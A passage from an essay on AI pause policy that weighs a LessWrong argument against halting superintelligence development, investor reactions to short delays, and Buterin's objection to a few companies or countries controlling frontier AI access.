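Some people reject holding back altogether. In the LessWrong post *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction, since everyone now alive would eventually die without it. On this view, a pause would probably become permanent, because fast AI progress depends on investors' money and investors are easily frightened. Once they left, only the slow improvement of computer chips would drive progress, and the other drivers of progress would be difficult to restart.

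The argument deserves more attention from advocates of long pauses, who usually assume that development can resume when it is safe. It is much weaker against short delays. Investors did not panic when Anthropic announced a short delay. They bought its shares that morning, though a single morning proves little. Nobody knows how investors would react to a mandatory stop of several years. A government that wanted to keep investors could let companies go on selling their existing models, as Lifland and colleagues' temporary pause would.

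Buterin instead objects to the prospect of a few people in one country deciding who gets to use the most important technology of the age. He sympathizes with open-weight developers in China and elsewhere, and finds it hard to take the label "distillation attackers" seriously. His objection need not apply to limits on capability growth that also cover the leading companies' own research. He has more reason to object when a leading company slows everyone else down and keeps its best model for itself.
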